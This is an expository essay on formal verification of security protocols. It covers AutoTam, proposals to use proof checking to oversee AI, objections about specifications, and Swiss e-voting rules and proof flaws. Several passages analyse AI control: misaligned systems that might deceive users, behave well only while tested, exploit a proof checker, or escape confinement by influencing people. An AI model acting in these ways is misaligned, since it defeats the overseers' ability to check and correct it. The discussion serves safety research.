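DeepMind's approach requires an enormous proof because the gap between libsignal's code and its security properties is so large. *AutoTam* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026) avoids most of that gap by having people write the program in a small programming language for protocols, also called AutoTam. An interpreter can run the program, and a translator can turn the same program into a formal model for Tamarin.

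A program consists of states and the transitions between them. A simplified step might look like this:

```
AwaitReply {
  Input { m = recv(fd, 64) }
}
Transition (AwaitReply, Finished) {
  nonce, tag = split(m, 32)
  RequireSize(tag, 32)
}
```

The program waits for a message, splits off the first 32 bytes, and moves to the next state only if another 32 bytes follow. If any statement in a transition fails, the program goes back and tries the next transition from the same state. AutoTam turns each transition into one Tamarin rule.

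For the translation to be accurate, the language has to forbid some things programmers normally do. Suppose a transition overwrites a variable and then fails. In Tamarin, a rule that doesn't apply changes nothing, but the real program would continue with the wrong value. AutoTam therefore doesn't let a transition change a variable that another transition from the same state still needs.

With these restrictions, Wilson and colleagues prove that the translation is sound. If Tamarin proves that a property holds in every run of the formal model, the property also holds in every run of the program, under the usual assumptions about the attacker and the primitives. The Protocol IR system lacked such a guarantee. AutoTam's guarantee does not cover `exists-trace` lemmas, so even if Tamarin finds a successful run of the model, the program may be unable to complete one. The developer can check this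 by running the program.

Earlier tools that extracted formal models from code usually restricted loops, and most left the user to model some of the protocol's state machine by hand. Cryspen's hax, for example, can translate annotated Rust functions for ProVerif, but the user has to add the part that starts the two roles. AutoTam translates the whole state machine, including loops. This should help with flaws like the one in SPDM, where the responder could switch modes mid-handshake, because the Tamarin file would include any such switch that the AutoTam program allowed.

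Wilson and colleagues used AutoTam for a signed Diffie-Hellman exchange and for WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and proved both implementations secure. Their version of WireGuard can communicate with existing ones, and they describe its speed as acceptable. Users still have to trust the interpreter and the C functions that perform the cryptographic operations. The researchers used simplified versions of the cryptography to test this code for memory errors with KLEE, which systematically explores the paths a program can take.

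AutoTam cannot be used on libsignal unless somebody rewrites Signal's protocol code in AutoTam's language. It is better suited to new protocols, whose developers can still choose a language that makes verification easier.

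## Whether a verifier can serve as an overseer: the proposals and the objections

Google DeepMind's agents wrote millions of lines of proof about Signal, and nobody had to trust the agents because Lean's kernel checked the proofs. Some researchers want to use proof checking to oversee AI systems much more widely. Others think that proofs can cover only a small part of what makes AI dangerous, or that the hard part is knowing what to prove.

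### The case for proofs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious proposal. They want the developers of high-risk AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
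- The *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Protocol verification has the same structure. The formal model and the attacker together are the world model, the property is the safety specification, and the verifier is a tool such as Tamarin.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because protocols, unlike bridges,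 face attackers who search for the one case the designers forgot to consider.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* has a narrower goal. It proposes formal verification as a way to audit the work, mainly code, of very useful AI systems that may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The main attraction is that the method is "totally independent of the model" that did the work. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a proof comes from an honest expert or from a system that is trying to deceive its users.

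In Britain, ARIA is spending public money on a related idea. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the first version of the programme, in 2024, aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA dropped that aim because timely international agreement had become less likely. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI systems to building verification tools. It now aims to make society more resilient by having AI produce software and infrastructure that come with proofs. Ammann includes cryptographic primitives among the AI-made products that should carry guarantees, and cryptographic libraries and protocols among the possible applications. The precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including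 a manned helicopter.

For primitives, such a guarantee would be modest, since even perfect code for HAWK-256 would not have prevented Claude's attack on its mathematics.

### Proofs about symbols and dangers in the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the most serious dangers of AI are in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave the other 80% or so.

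Dickson is equally doubtful about proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make anything harmful. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require an accurate simulation of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

A comment published with Dickson's essay replies that nobody had proposed anything so broad. One actual proposal was a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of those pathogens but not a simulation of the body. Other defenders of formal methods add that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. The synthesizer is a more realistic goal, but it could still make a pathogen that nobody had listed.

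Protocols avoid much of this problem. Their messages are already symbols, so a formal model doesn't have to predict physics or biology. It doesn't have to predict the network either, because the Dolev-Yao attacker may do anything to a message in transit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models in general deliberately overstate what can happen in this way, where feasible. But some facts about the world still matter. The Selfie attack on TLS 1.3 depended on how people distribute keys, and the flaw in small card payments depended on when a shop's terminal contacts the bank.

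Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. This is easier to check with software, since anyone can compare two files bit by bit. But the proofs about Signal concern a test program, not the app on people's phones.

### Verified software and unverified AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs against general properties, supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to larger claims for it in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). One objection is that AI systems are far too big to verify. Even a small one consists of billions of numbers, and an analyst who simplifies the arithmetic gets conclusions about a different system. This is a good argument against trying to prove that a language model is safe, but it doesn't apply to auditing a protocol that a language model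 has proposed, because the verifier checks only the protocol.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that proposals like that of Dalrymple and colleagues only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. For protocols, verification and threat modelling overlap, as when Bhargavan and colleagues used ProVerif's attack traces to build up their list of exceptions for TLS.

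His last objection is that verified software, however welcome, does not replace safety work on general AI. Learned systems will remain better than conventional software at some tasks. And a user can turn an AI system that only gives advice into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers automatically.

The advocates largely concede this point. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* states that code may satisfy every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified, and that a very capable system might escape its confinement by influencing the people around it. Ammann hopes that AI can help with verification without people having to trust it blindly, but adds that how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof that a protocol keeps a key secret is no evidence about how the AI system that designed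 it will behave on its next task.

One reader of the Scalable Formal Oversight programme worried that this research could make misaligned AI systems better at programming in general. The author shared the concern but guessed that AI would surpass people at software engineering in less than two years anyway. The author wanted some means of control available by then.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

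The most general objection applies to protocols as much as to anything else. A proof settles whether a claim follows from the specification, but not whether the specification is right. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which is about AI-written specifications for programs, gives the usual form of a correctness claim:

```
for all x, y:   P(x) and y = C(x)   →   Q(x, y)
```

Here C is the program, P is the condition its input must meet, and Q is what must be true of its output. The formula does not include what the user wanted. If Q is true of every output, every program counts as correct, and if no input meets P, the proof is vacuous.

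Miranda calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all", presumably because people stop looking for flaws once they have a proof. A commenter on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues that nobody can check from inside a formal system whether a specification matches the world, so better tools for writing specifications only move the problem elsewhere. The programme's author agreed, and had already called specification the root issue and said that nobody had "even remotely solved" it.

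Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental as well as practical. The argument includes a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This proof alone doesn't settle the question, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. Tools routinely decide whether a protocol has an attack within a fixed number of sessions, although that problem is also NP-complete.

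A more practical response is to test specifications as programmers test code. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has AI agents translate descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, and makes those specifications executable so that researchers can run them on test cases. *AuXSpec* (2026) also uses executable specifications, and notes that test cases in Lean do not directly give low-effort feedback on whether a specification is right.

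There is no list of correct outputs to check a protocol against, but a security property can be tested on older protocols with known flaws. Someone who writes a property for mutual authentication can first try it on the original Needham-Schroeder protocol. If the verifier proves it, the property or the attacker model is too weak. DeepMind's researchers did something similar when they put two old bugs back into Signal. The method finds only weaknesses that correspond to known flaws. Even so, a test on a small protocol open to reflection might have exposed the weak authentication property that caused the ProVerif study of TLS 1.3 to miss the Selfie attack.

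### Who may write the specification

Lahiri (2026, *Intent Formalization*) observes that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review, and argues that formal specifications then become the only scalable way to check that the code does what its users want. Lahiri also thinks AI could feasibly generate the specifications along with the code. But if one AI system writes both, a successful proof shows only that they are consistent with each other.

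*Specula* (2026) presents AI agents that write specifications of existing system software without human help, so that a model checker can search for faults. The risk is limited because an engineer can compare any reported fault with what the existing code does. When an AI system proposes a new protocol, a mistake in the specification may instead produce a proof, and then nobody has a reason to look further.

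People can have the same conflict of interest. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a case study of online banking software in which one person wrote the specification and also judged whether the AI-written code was correct. The paper lists this dual role among its own weaknesses.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why independence matters. If each of two safety components fails at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. By the same reasoning, two independent reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten would both miss only one in a hundred. But two copies of the same language model may well misread a sentence in the same way, so the second would add little. MASTA assigns the rules and the lemmas to different agents, but all the agents run on one language model.

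For a new protocol, the designer can reasonably write the part of the formal model that describes the messages, as long as programmers build from that file, because there is then no separate description that the model could misrepresent. Somebody else should choose the properties and the attacker, preferably before the design begins. This is practical because many protocols need the same few properties, such as secrecy and Lowe's four grades of authentication. It is harder to decide who should write the labels, because they belong to the properties but are written inside the protocol's rules, where the designer could leave one out.

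The specification also can't stay completely fixed. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* describes formal specifications as "living things", since AI agents often need to report a problem with the original. A designer could request a change, but someone else would have to approve it.

Whoever writes the files, a person who wants to rely on the proof still has to read several parts of them:

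- the attacker's powers, including which keys it can steal and when
- the rules that hand out keys, and the roles that each key holder can play
- every lemma, with its exceptions
- the position of each label that a lemma refers to
- anything that the verifier accepts as an assumption
- the lemmas which show that an honest run is possible

The specification of a protocol with three messages might take a page or two. The formal model of SPDM spreads the same information over about 3,800 lines, and the proofs about Signal depend on 26,000 trusted lines. A sufficiently capable AI system might also exploit a fault in the checker, and reading the specification would not reveal that.

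### What Swiss law requires of online voting

Swiss law already requires proofs about an online voting protocol and assigns responsibility for checking them. Swiss cantons (states) held more than 300 trials of online voting between 2004 and 2019. The trials stopped after outsiders found serious flaws in a system from Swiss Post. New rules, set out in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022), came into force in July 2022.

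The main property is "complete verifiability", which the Swiss Federal Chancellery defines as the ability to detect any manipulation that falsifies the result, while votes remain secret. Voters must be able to check that the system received their vote as they entered it, and auditors must be able to check that the system counted all the votes correctly. Voters do their check by comparing the codes shown on the screen after voting with those on a sheet they received by post.

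The rules also define the attacker, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* explains the choices. Voters must be able to detect a changed vote even if the attacker controls their computer, the central server and all but one of four "control components", separate machines that help process the votes. The chance of guessing a code must be at most one in a thousand. For secrecy, however, designers may assume that the attacker does not control the voter's computer. The Chancellery calls this a conscious decision in favor of ease of use. Readers may disagree with that decision, but the assumption is publicly documented.

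An annex to the ordinance requires two proofs that the protocol meets these requirements, one symbolic and one computational. Both must refer directly to the protocol description that developers use to build the system. So the government defines the property to be proved and the attacker it must hold against, while the provider supplies the protocol, the formal model and the proofs.

The Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations itself, from bodies that must be independent of the provider. Under the old rules, the cantons or the system's operator commissioned most of the certification. The Chancellery concluded that this had "not been effective", because certifiers had missed significant flaws that independent experts found once the source code was public. The federal government expected extra one-off costs of about 1.25 million Swiss francs for the first stage of the new trials,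 with these examinations among the main expenses.

The rules require other safeguards besides proofs and examiners. Anyone can download the source code and documents anonymously, and a permanent reward programme pays people who report flaws. To limit the damage if everyone misses a flaw, online voting may cover no more than 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's, even if the system is completely verifiable. Swiss citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities do not count towards these limits.

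### Proofs that passed and elections that could be wrong

The Spanish company Scytl developed sVote 2.1, the system that failed in 2019, with Swiss Post. It was a candidate for use by up to 100% of voters and came with a document called a security proof. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found several independent ways to manipulate votes and still pass verification. One of the weaknesses was also in version 1.0, which four cantons had used in elections since 2016.

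Much of sVote's security depended on zero-knowledge proofs. The software on a voter's computer had to prove that the encrypted vote matched the values from which the servers calculate the voter's codes, without revealing the vote. In an interactive proof of this kind, the other party picks a random challenge after seeing what the prover has committed to. sVote replaced the challenge with a hash, which is a standard method, but left something out:

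```
sVote:    challenge = hash(part of the statement, commitments)
Correct:  challenge = hash(whole statement, commitments)
```

Because the hash did not cover the whole statement, a cheater could choose the rest of it afterwards. Malicious software could then submit a nonsense vote and still get the right codes back, so the voter would think everything had worked. In March 2019, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported that the same kind of mistake allowed false proofs of decryption, which would let a dishonest server change valid votes. The verification would have passed, though somebody might have noticed the resulting nonsense votes in the count. The repair resembles the one for late client authentication in TLS 1.3, where the signature also had to cover more of the exchange.

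The proof method that sVote used is secure if the statement is fixed in advance, and Haines and colleagues stress that the fault was in applying it where the prover could choose the statement. The security proof document also described a different decryption proof from the one in the protocol specification. The document's version seems to be correct, but the system implemented the specification's version. As with BAN logic, the analysts had verified something slightly better than the real design. The new requirement that proofs refer directly to the developers' protocol description addresses this mistake.

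A symbolic verifier would probably not have found these flaws, because it normally treats a zero-knowledge proof as ideal. People found them by reading the specification and the code. Haines and colleagues give much of the credit to the Swiss rules on public review, and doubt that voting systems in countries without such rules are any more secure. Swiss Post had released the files under a confidentiality agreement, but these researchers got them from copies circulating online. No version of sVote was used in the Swiss federal elections that October.

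### A ballot check that always succeeds

Swiss Post now publishes ProVerif files for its newer voting system, and the Chancellery has outside academics review them. Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider (2025), in *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System*, confirm that ProVerif verifies every file with the expected results. They still found mistakes by reading the files. One function is supposed to check the zero-knowledge proof that comes with a ballot. According to the reviewers, it calculates whether the proof is valid and then ignores the answer. In shortened form:

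```
let Ok1 = VerifP(...) in
true
```

The reviewers call this a minor issue, which seems fair for the proof itself. A formal model that accepts invalid ballots gives the attacker more freedom than the real system does, so a property that holds in every run of the model should also hold with the check in place. However, the reviewers don't discuss why ProVerif could prove individual verifiability without a working ballot check, even though faulty ballot proofs broke that property in 2019. Either something else in the files rules out invalid ballots, or the property is too weak to need the check.

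An earlier version of the vote-secrecy files had a more dangerous kind of mistake. The step in which a control component records a confirmed vote required a condition that could never be true, so the step never happened in the formal model and the proof did not cover anything that might follow from it. Swiss Post has since corrected the condition.

The formal model also still differs from the real system in other ways. It omits the protocol for setting up an election, assigning the starting data instead, and it leaves some context out of the ballot proofs. Radomirović and colleagues pointed out both omissions a year earlier, though they accept that the missing setup protocol may be tolerable for now. A broader revision of the symbolic proofs is planned for a future release.
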